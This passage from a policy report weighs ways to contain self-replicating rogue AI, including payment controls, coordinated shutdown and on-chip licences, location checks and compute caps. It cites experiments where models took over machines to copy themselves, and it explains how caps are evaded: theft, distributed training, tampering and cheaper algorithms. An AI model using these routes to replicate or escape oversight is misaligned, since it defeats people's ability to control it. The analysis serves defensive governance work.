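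Payment controls work similarly. Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze suspicious accounts, and a rented copy stops when its bill goes unpaid. Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100 costs only $24–48 a day, which a small fraud could cover. The 3-trillion-weight model costs $1,400–2,300 a day, and a steady income of that size is much harder to hide.

Cryptocurrency weakens these controls where providers accept it. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that rent servers with Bitcoin and set up successors on them. A person starts the first agent, and each later one follows economic settings inherited from its parent. The researchers tested the agents' real code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a market for rented servers, but had not yet tried a full-scale live version, in which providers could have noticed the agents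 and closed their accounts. These agents distribute files, which takes much less computing power than running a capable AI model, so they would cost less to operate than self-replicating AI.

Neither kind of control affects an agent that steals its computing power. In the experiments by Air and colleagues and by Zhou and Freeman, no copy had to pay or identify itself, because each took over a machine. Stricter rental rules would make theft more attractive, so they need to be paired with better security on the machines worth stealing.

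### Shutting the copies down

A coordinated shutdown of the AI's copies would involve cloud companies, internet providers, police forces and the owners of infected machines, probably in many countries. No single participant could order it, and the copies would have no central server to disconnect.

Whether it works depends on how quickly copies multiply and how long each one lasts. Suppose a population doubles every D days when nobody interferes, and defenders remove copies at a steady rate that would halve it every H days. After t days, a population that started at N₀ is

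N₀ × 2^(t/D − t/H)

It shrinks only if H is smaller than D, so defenders have to remove copies faster than the copies multiply.

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to have a doubling time of days. Suppose it doubles every five days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders took that long to remove half the copies, the population would still double every ten days and grow about 500-fold in three months. If they took four days, the population would halve every 20 days, and a thousand copies would take about 200 days to fall to one.

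Slow replicators may be harder to control than the formula suggests, because it leaves out several difficulties. The last surviving copies are likely to be the best hidden, and a single one can start replicating again. An adaptable agent could also change its methods when defenders discover them. Removal is harder on some machines, too. A cloud company can switch off a server in minutes, but the owner of an infected TV box may never learn about the infection.

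Each copy in Air and colleagues' experiment took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If suitable targets were plentiful, the doubling time could fall to hours, and investigators working case by case would be unable to keep up. For now, the scarcity of vulnerable machines with good chips probably limits replication more than any planned response would. A coordinated shutdown can at best keep the number of copies small, and it works better the earlier it begins.

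### When anyone can download a comparable model

The strongest objection to limits at a single developer is that they become pointless once anyone can download an equally capable model. A company can cap its outbound data, restrict its agents to a short allowlist and give them small quotas, but none of this stops someone from downloading another company's model and telling it to spread.

For replication, that point has probably arrived. GLM-5.2 is open-weight and has already completed the sequence in Zhou and Freeman's simplified test. Every Qwen model that succeeded in Air and colleagues' experiment is also public, so a person who wants to start a rogue population no longer needs to steal a model.

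Open-weight models are not far behind the strongest closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, the model that made working copies in 81% of Air and colleagues' attempts. On long simulated attacks, it matched only the older Opus 4.5.

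Open models are also cheap to run, so a rogue copy would need less income. At the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

The gap could widen again. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, a large Chinese model due for open release that July, was well behind the latest leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). These measurements cover hacking, which is only one of the skills a replicator needs.

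Supporters reply that the limits offer protection until comparable models become public. AISI calls such a period an "adaptation buffer", during which people can strengthen their defences before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widespread. If the gap is four to seven months, fully containing a model released in December 2026 would give people until some time between April and July 2027 to prepare. Software companies could use the model in the meantime to find and fix the flaws that a rogue copy would exploit.

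That benefit is real but temporary, and it depends on people using the time. Many owners of cheap devices will not install a fix within four months, or ever. The interval matters most for the strongest unreleased models, because a rogue copy could have abilities that outside defenders have not had a chance to prepare for. Defenders facing rogue copies of an older open model would at least have better AI than the copies themselves.

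Some limits still work despite the objection. An open-weight model needs hardware to run, so cloud companies' quotas, identity checks and payment controls apply to it as much as to a stolen one. These limits are the most worth strengthening against models that are already public. But they depend on dangerous models being too large to run on hardware that people can buy in a shop, and small models have been catching up quickly.

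## How AI chips could enforce limits on their own use

A limit built into an AI chip stays with the chip wherever it is used, unlike a cloud company's quota. Researchers call such limits hardware-enabled mechanisms, although some would need only new firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI chips are a practical place for limits because a few companies make nearly all of them. High-end AI chips for data centres were also less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them would not affect almost all other electronics.

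### Permits that run out

The simplest design is a meter with an expiring licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that chipmakers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. The licence is a small file that specifies one chip, a serial number and how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the chip may run for. A regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one.

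1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no work.
4. If one passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the permitted cycles to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

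Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which is about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Other versions count arithmetic operations or memory transfers. A chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping.

A stop command would be simpler, but the chip's owner could block it by unplugging the network. With expiring licences, the chip needs new permission to keep running, which the owner can't forge. These licences also work for chips with no internet connection, because someone can carry the licence file in on a storage device.

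Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building authorisation checks into the circuits of future chips. Each chip would have thousands of small "security blocks", each performing an essential job, such as routing data, only while it had some usage allowance left. To get more allowance, a block would generate a random number, have the regulator sign it, and verify the signature. The number would be different each time, so an old signature could not be reused. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

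In 2024 Petrie estimated that firmware-based licensing would take three to six months to develop, and Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that no current hardware has such licensing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms are at "low technological readiness", with no functional prototypes, even though the H100 already has counters that track its operations. Only the chipmaker can sign new firmware for its chips, and so far chipmakers have had little reason to limit their own products. This is probably a bigger obstacle than engineering difficulty.

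### A licence against a large training run

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training makes use of 40% of that. It then does 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report their models, needs

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 30,000 of these chips would need about 96 days.

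Suppose the regulator learns of an unapproved run just after issuing licences to all 30,000 chips, and refuses to issue any more. The chips keep working until those licences expire.

| Length of each licence | Share of the run completed before the chips stop | Licences one chip uses in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% | about 1,800 |
| 1 week | 7% | about 260 |
| 30 days | 31% | about 60 |
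| 90 days | 93% | about 20 |

A 90-day licence would be almost useless against this run, but shorter licences could use up a chip's storage for recording them. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip records used licences in one-way electronic fuses, and an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. That is probably enough for monthly licences but not for daily ones. The regulator could avoid this limit by signing a fresh random number for each licence, but it would then have to answer a new request from every chip each time. The developer could also hoard licences before starting the run, so before sending more, the regulator would need signed evidence that each chip had used its old ones.

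A per-chip allowance limits the size of a training run only if someone also limits the number of chips. About 96,000 chips, each with a single 30-day licence, could do all 10²⁶ operations. The regulator therefore has to check each owner's total, but can't tell from it whether the chips are training a model or doing ordinary work. A cloud company with 100,000 chips uses 2.9 million chip-days every month, perhaps entirely to answer customers' requests. A regulator can use the licences to stop a run, but needs another way to find it.

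Most people would notice no change in services such as chatbots, because data centre software could fetch and install licences automatically. A researcher who rents eight chips for a month uses 240 chip-days, less than 0.01% of the example run, and a regulator could approve that routinely.

The companies that operate the chips would have to report which chips they hold and keep spare licences in case the licensing service failed. In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off, so a restart on the second day of a 30-day licence would waste about four weeks. Storing several short licences on the chip instead would waste less.

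### Limits on how many chips can work together

A regulator who can't tell what chips are computing could limit how many of them work on the same job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests letting an approved group of chips communicate at full speed while drastically restricting their links to anything outside the group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls such a group a pod.

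The limit would slow training much more than everyday use. To train a model together, pods would have to keep exchanging sets of changes to its weights, each about as large as the weights themselves. For a 2 TB model, each exchange over a link of 1 GB per second would take 33 minutes, which is far too slow for ordinary training. A pod of 100 chips working alone would avoid these exchanges but would need about 79 years to complete the example run. For everyday use, the same 1 GB per second link could carry a 3-kilobyte page of text to more than 300,000 users every second.

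Builders could enforce the limit by using fast cables within each pod and slow ones leading out of it. Encryption is more flexible. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a scheme in which each chip's security hardware encrypts everything the chip sends and gives the key only to chips on an approved list, so other chips can't read the data. They estimate that encrypting the H100's fastest links would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting the slower links out of the server about 0.5%.

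Eight H100s can't hold the 3-trillion-weight model from the earlier replication example, so pods of eight would block ordinary use of very large models as well as training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also warns that connection limits could disrupt other kinds of work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says these limits probably won't remain useful for long, because developers are learning to train models over slower links.

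### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are meant mainly to catch smuggling. They rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond.

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that is unique to that chip, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

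If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × t ÷ 2 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Suppose an exporter sold a chip for use in Malaysia and the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors openly selling restricted chips in Shenzhen. That is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

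A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has extracted its secret key. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because networks are often congested.

A location check limits a chip's use only if failing it has a consequence. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require new chips to prove their location to function. Even then, a 30,000-chip training run could go ahead in any permitted building, because the check does not depend on what the chips are doing.

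Location checking is the only one of these designs on the market. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described Nvidia's version in December 2025 as optional software that checks a chip's location using delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. The software is now part of a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the service, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Congress is considering a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

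Fleet Intelligence reports on chips but does not stop them. It covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a leading developer might use for one large training run. It can cryptographically confirm the identity of chips from Nvidia's two newest generations but not from the H100's generation, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that fail to comply.

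### A second processor on the data path

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would allow people to change the rules after the chips were installed. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned a three-part report on the idea. The overview, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describes two main components:

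- The **guarantee processor** is a small, general-purpose computer with a published design. It monitors the AI chip, checks its work against a set of rules and can block work that breaks them.
- The **secure enclosure** is a sealed case around both processors. If sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

Petrie and Aarne favour placing the guarantee processor's hardware on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip, an arrangement they call an interlock. Like the verified agent framework described earlier, it puts a small, auditable part at the boundary of a large part that people can't audit, so the designers don't have to trust the inside of the AI chip.

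Their most detailed example is a cap on the total number of operations that go into a model. It works as follows:

1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory. Its guarantee processor creates a new ID for the session and sets that ID's count to zero.
2. The count rises as the chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every ID that contributed to the data, with the count for each.
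4. The receiving processor adds any new IDs to its own log. If an ID is already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. If the counts in a log add up to more than the cap, the processor halts the work.

Each chip's operations need a separate count so that the same work isn't counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log instead lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

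This solves the main problem with the licence meter. In the 30,000-chip run, all the chips use one another's results, so their counts combine and the run stops at 10²⁶. Eight chips that answer customers on their own would take nearly 1,000 years to add that much to the count that came with the model's weights.

A developer might try to evade the cap by stopping just below it, saving the model and loading it again as if it were ordinary data with no history. Petrie and Aarne would let in small amounts of unexplained data freely, but hold large amounts for three months unless an auditor had vouched for them. They estimate that reaching 10²⁷ operations in stages would then take at least 30 months.

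Many other rules are harder to write. Petrie and colleagues point out that if a model searches software for flaws, the chip can't detect whether someone intends to fix or exploit them. In Dalrymple's original vision for flexHEG, every chip would enforce all the rules by itself, without reporting to anyone. The 2025 reports, which Dalrymple co-wrote in part, conclude that early versions probably can't work that way and will need some reporting and physical inspections.

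### Building it and updating the rules

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding flexHEG functions to AI hardware:

| Method | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Signed records of what the chips did | The owner can run different software |
| New firmware | Simple enforced rules, such as licences, on some existing chips | Depends on the chipmaker and on the chip's existing security |
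| Added parts, such as a new network card | Control over traffic between servers | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
| Circuits built into the AI chip | The best security and access to data | Takes years and needs the chipmaker's help |

They recommend the network card for an outside team, because it already handles traffic between servers and data centres can replace it. Their estimates for the enclosure, the guarantee processor and the checking software add up to at least 50–90 person-years of work, in a programme costing $10–100 million. The parts could be deployed within two to four years if they fitted easily into existing systems. If the functions had to be built into new AI chips, those chips would take roughly four to eight years to replace older ones in the most advanced AI development.

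The target in the April 2025 reports was large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely for the full design. The one flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power use.

Confidential computing, one of the technologies chips would need to enforce such limits, has improved. It encrypts data in use and lets others verify which software a chip is running. In early 2025, Nvidia's version did not yet work properly across several AI chips. By October 2026, according to Super Protocol (2026), it supported groups of up to eight chips in one generation of servers and 72-chip racks in the next. This makes it easier to verify what a large group of chips has done, but it doesn't cap their use.

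If states shared control of the rules, they would also need a way to change them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a small group of states or blocs approve each update. With three approvers, the system might work like this:

- A new set of rules needs all three signatures.
- Each set expires after about three months, and chips without a current set stop working.
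- Any two approvers can extend the existing set if the three can't agree on a new one.

One approver could then block a new rule, but it would take two refusing to sign to shut down everybody's chips. Two could also publicly agree to a stricter rule while secretly extending the old one for their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping the signing keys in devices that number every signature, so nobody can issue two conflicting versions.

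The three-month lifetime has the same weakness as the 90-day licence. An owner could put off installing a new rule until the old set expired, and three months is almost long enough to finish the example run.

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it limits | What must be trusted | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | Running time or operations per chip | The meter, the record of used licences and the regulator's key | Detailed designs but no known working prototype |
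| Connection limits | How many chips can train one model | The wiring or encryption, and training's need for fast links | Proposals, though encrypted links exist |
| Location checks | Where a chip may run, if failing has consequences | The chip's secret key and the landmark servers | On the market, but only for reporting |
| FlexHEG | Anything the guarantee processor can check, such as total training operations | The enclosure, the guarantee processor, its rules and the factories | Early research, with some parts available |

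### Who controls the off-switch

One objection is that these functions would let a government or company disable other people's computers. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a backdoor, or hidden way in. TRT World reports that Nvidia firmly denies this. Nvidia can point out that customers install the software themselves and that it has no kill switch, but that defence wouldn't work for a licensing system. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a licence for general use is "effectively a remote off-switch".

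The designers' main answer is to divide control of the switch. Suppose five states hold signing keys. If a licence needs all five signatures, any one state can stop the chips. If it needs only one, a chip stops only when all five refuse, but any state can license its own forbidden project. Requiring three signatures reduces both risks without removing either. A system that can stop a determined state can also be used against an innocent one, so the number of signatures to require depends on whether people fear wrongful shutdowns or forbidden projects more.

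Another answer is to guarantee some computing that nobody can switch off, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose licence had expired could still work in a small group, or run models that the authorities had already approved. But nobody could force owners to install fixes to these permanent rules, so a loophole might stay open for the life of the chip. Aarne and Petrie would also restrict enforcement to specialised AI chips and keep it off personal devices.

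Location limits raise a similar problem, because whoever runs the landmark servers could disable a chip by not replying to it. Singling out one owner would be harder if chips contacted the servers anonymously and accepted replies from several countries' landmarks.

The signing keys would be a new target for attackers. A thief who copied them could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie (2025) proposes having several parties sign each licence, using different keys for different batches of chips, and keeping backups in different places. Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop the chips at once, but longer licences also let a forbidden run continue for longer. A one-day licence leaves time for only 1% of the example run, but with no spare licences, a two-day outage would also cut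 off every hospital and business that relied on the chips.

The security hardware could itself contain a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the design and taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a factory had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. If it had sabotaged ten, the chance would be about 1%. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run, which needs thousands of compromised chips, than the theft of a model, which may need just one.

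Rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, and the device would work only when both processors agreed. Neither bloc could then secretly unlock the device, but a faulty or sabotaged processor from either one could stop it from working.

The designers also propose a version with no off-switch, in which the chips only produce signed evidence about their work and the owners decide whether to share it. If an owner refused or the evidence showed a violation, other states would have to respond by ordinary means, such as sanctions or abandoning the agreement. Aarne and Petrie think this version would probably be more stable between rival powers. If the chips enforced the rules, a state that secretly found a way to unlock its own chips could veto any rule change while its rivals remained bound. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this might lead major states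 to reject such an agreement.

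## What chip-level caps would stop, and what weakens them

If every AI chip in the world had an expiring licence and counted the operations that go into each model, and both limits worked, nobody could finish a secret training run above the threshold. The example run of 10²⁶ operations takes 30,000 chips about 96 days, and the chips would halt it at the limit even if no inspector knew of it. Stolen and smuggled chips would stop working when their licences ran out, so with 30-day licences a thief would get at most a month's use.

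The limits would also stop someone from running many copies of a very large stolen model. A thousand copies of the 3-trillion-weight model need 24,000 chips, which a regulator would have to license. Answering questions barely raises the count, so only the licence helps here. The licence fails if the thieves use chips already licensed to a legitimate company.

Any practical cap would still allow much smaller jobs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. Fine-tuning, or briefly training an existing model further, might use 100 million tokens on a model with 70 billion weights. That takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a little over a day on one chip, and can be enough to remove the model's safeguards. Training a 27-billion-weight model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2% of the threshold. In the experiment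 by Air and colleagues, a model of that size copied itself across four countries. Modest use of an existing model needs only a chip or two with ordinary licences.

### Tampering by a state that owns the chips

A government that holds the chips in its own buildings can have its best laboratories spend years trying to open them. Petrie and Aarne distinguish protection that reveals tampering from protection that disables the chip before an attacker gets in. The first is enough if the chips only have to produce evidence about past work, provided inspectors can find the signs of tampering. Chips that have to enforce a limit on future work need the second, because evidence of tampering will not stop a state that no longer minds being caught.

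The second kind is much harder to build. Aarne and Petrie write that physical defences are a far less established science than cryptography and that mathematical proof helps less with them. They expect existing commercial designs to fall short because chip companies build for lower stakes and rush to release new products. A limit in firmware can stop software attacks but is still vulnerable to some physical ones.

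The main obstacles for a state would be the risk of discovery and chips that destroy themselves when an attempt to open them fails. Labour alone would not stop it. If a technician needed a full day to open one chip safely, 100 technicians could prepare the 30,000 chips for the example run in 300 working days.

Aarne and Petrie's reply relies mostly on detecting violations. Breaking a rule about AI development takes many chips, which gives inspectors and intelligence agencies more to find. If a state had tampered with 30% of the chips in a known data centre, and the tampering left marks, inspectors who opened ten chips at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. A state would therefore do better to divert chips to a secret site, so the designers also want a registry of chips and data centres. Two rival blocs could build the enclosures for each other's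 chips, or several blocs could each add a layer around the same chip.

This seems to work well against secret cheating, but less well against a state that perfects its method on a few chips, leaves the agreement and then opens the rest. In this example, the cap would give the other states about 300 working days of warning, but it wouldn't stop the run.

### Chips already sold

If chipmakers began work in December 2026 on limits built into their circuits, chips without them would remain useful for the most advanced AI development until between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for redesigning all the leading chips, then another 2.7–3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old. The second figure comes from the research institute Epoch AI and assumes that the world's stock of chips keeps growing quickly. Slower growth would leave the old chips useful for longer.

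Even then, the old chips would exist, and the example run, spread over a year, takes about 8,000 of them. An Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. The run would therefore use less than 2% of one company's stock.

The designers would update the firmware on old chips where possible, attach parts to others, and register the rest. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but argue that this matters less because the most powerful models pose the greatest international risk and need far more computing power. Their argument depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and that amount keeps falling.

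### Training spread over many sites

A developer could put 1,000 chips in each of 30 buildings instead of 30,000 in one. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, each building would draw about 1.4 megawatts instead of 42, which would make it much easier to overlook.

Developers can also get around limits on the connections between chips by spreading out training so that the chips exchange data less often. In the earlier 2 TB example, each exchange takes 33 minutes, which rules out ordinary training. But if developers learn to train with one exchange a day, exchanges would take up only about 2% of their time. To make daily exchanges impossible, the regulator would have to cut the link speed from 1 GB per second to below 23 MB per second, and developers could respond by compressing the data.

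Distributed training is a serious problem for connection limits but a minor one for a cap on counted operations, provided that every chip taking part has the counter. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the log travels with the data, so the operations at 30 small sites add up to the same total as they would at one large site. A developer could strip out the log by passing the data through an ordinary computer, but that would trigger the three-month hold on unexplained data.

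### Makers outside the agreement

If only some manufacturers fit caps, customers who want to avoid them have a reason to buy elsewhere. Huawei, for example, sells AI chips of its own design in China, and a cap built into Nvidia's chips would not affect them. Makers can also design chips to fall just outside a rule. After the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 in 2022, Nvidia sold China a version with slower connections, the A800.

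Aarne and Petrie propose an international body that would register chip factories and oversee production. National intelligence agencies would look for undeclared plants, much as they do for nuclear technology. Aarne and Petrie expect the definition of a relevant chip to need regular renegotiation. They want the added parts to fit many makers' chips at short notice, partly so that countries without access to the newest Nvidia models could join. Few companies can make advanced chips, which helps, but the plan still needs the governments of all the important ones to agree. Until they do, the cap limits only the customers of the makers that have joined.

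### When the same ability takes less computing

Even a cap on every chip would weaken as developers found ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, report that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is roughly a threefold fall each year. If an ability takes C operations today, then after t years it takes

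C ÷ 3ᵗ

After two years, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ (10²⁶ ÷ 9). A threshold still set at 10²⁶ would not cover new models as capable as the ones it was written to cover. The table continues the calculation for the example chip.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 30,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 96 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 2.6 years |
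| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 days | 11 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4 days | 15 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 10 hours | 12 days |

Faster chips would shorten all these times. The same efficiency gains also help anyone who trains right up to the cap. After two years, a permitted run of 10²⁶ operations achieves what would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ at the start.

The rate is uncertain, and threefold may be too low. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time has fallen from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, a 33-fold gain. Some of that comes from using the hardware better, which reduces running time without necessarily reducing the number of operations. Gains on a tiny model may also not carry over to large ones. But METR very roughly estimates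 that each 1% of speed took 16 hours of human work, which makes the whole gain about three person-years. A cap on large training runs would do little to prevent research that uses such small models and so little labor.

A regulator cares most about how fast others can catch up with an ability that somebody already has. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong forum post, estimates that the compute needed to catch up falls 44-fold a year in one version of its analysis, though its title gives 60-fold. Catching up is presumably easier than reaching the ability first, partly because later developers can copy published methods and train on stronger models' answers. At the 44-fold rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 5 × 10²² in two years, which 1,000 chips could do in a day and a half.

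Keeping the training methods secret would slow this down, but methods are harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways the methods could leak, including casual conversations and conference talks. A cap on outbound data would not stop an engineer from sharing what they remember about the training.

The strongest evidence that a fixed threshold is already becoming less effective comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* from IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers.

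backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to have used more. Nesov's example supposes that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that this year's improvements cut the requirement threefold. Matching it would then still take 10²⁶. These figures are guesses, but even if they are right, another year of threefold gains would put Fable 5.0's abilities well below the threshold.

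Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would gain about two years at a threefold annual rate and seven months at a 44-fold annual rate. It would also cover anyone who used 3,000 chips for three months. Each further cut brings the limit closer to ordinary business and university work, where a regulator would have many more runs to approve and be much less likely to spot the dangerous one.

### What the 2026 figures for loss show

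Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Testers calculate it by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses on the company's own code. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.91) ≈ 40% for the correct token. A later model scored about 0.76, or 47%, and began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

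In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from these data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown. The acceleration makes it risky to base a threshold on a trend that ended in 2023.

But the sevenfold figure can't replace the three in C ÷ 3ᵗ, because it measures how fast loss fell, and loss falls both when developers find better methods and when they use more chips. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. A cap would limit the extra compute but not the better methods, and outsiders can't separate their effects without knowing how much compute went into each model.

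Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. It describes the model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, whereas much recent progress came from later training in reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports a comparison by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, of loss with the company's internal index of ability:

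| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A count of operations, unlike loss, can include the later training if the rule covers it. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that three of four direct measures of ability had accelerated by April, driven by reasoning models. This and the loss figures suggest that threefold a year is now too slow, though nobody can yet say by how much.

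### The law in December 2026

The rules now in force place duties on companies, and the chips do not enforce them. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a US licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. This licence is a government permission, not the expiring file in Petrie's design. A company that ignores the rule may face penalties, but its chips run as before.

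The rule could still have a large effect. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot would still release models, but with considerable delays.

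Congress is still considering the location-check bill. As of 3 December, it was also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). A location requirement would be the first of these measures to change what the chips do.

| Measure | Status | What happens to a chip that breaks the rule |
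|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote use | In force | It keeps working |
| Nvidia's monitoring requirement for some foreign cloud companies | Announced | Nvidia has disclosed no penalty |
| Location checks on exports | Before Congress | Depends on the final law |
| Expiring licences or operation counts | No law requires them | It would stop |

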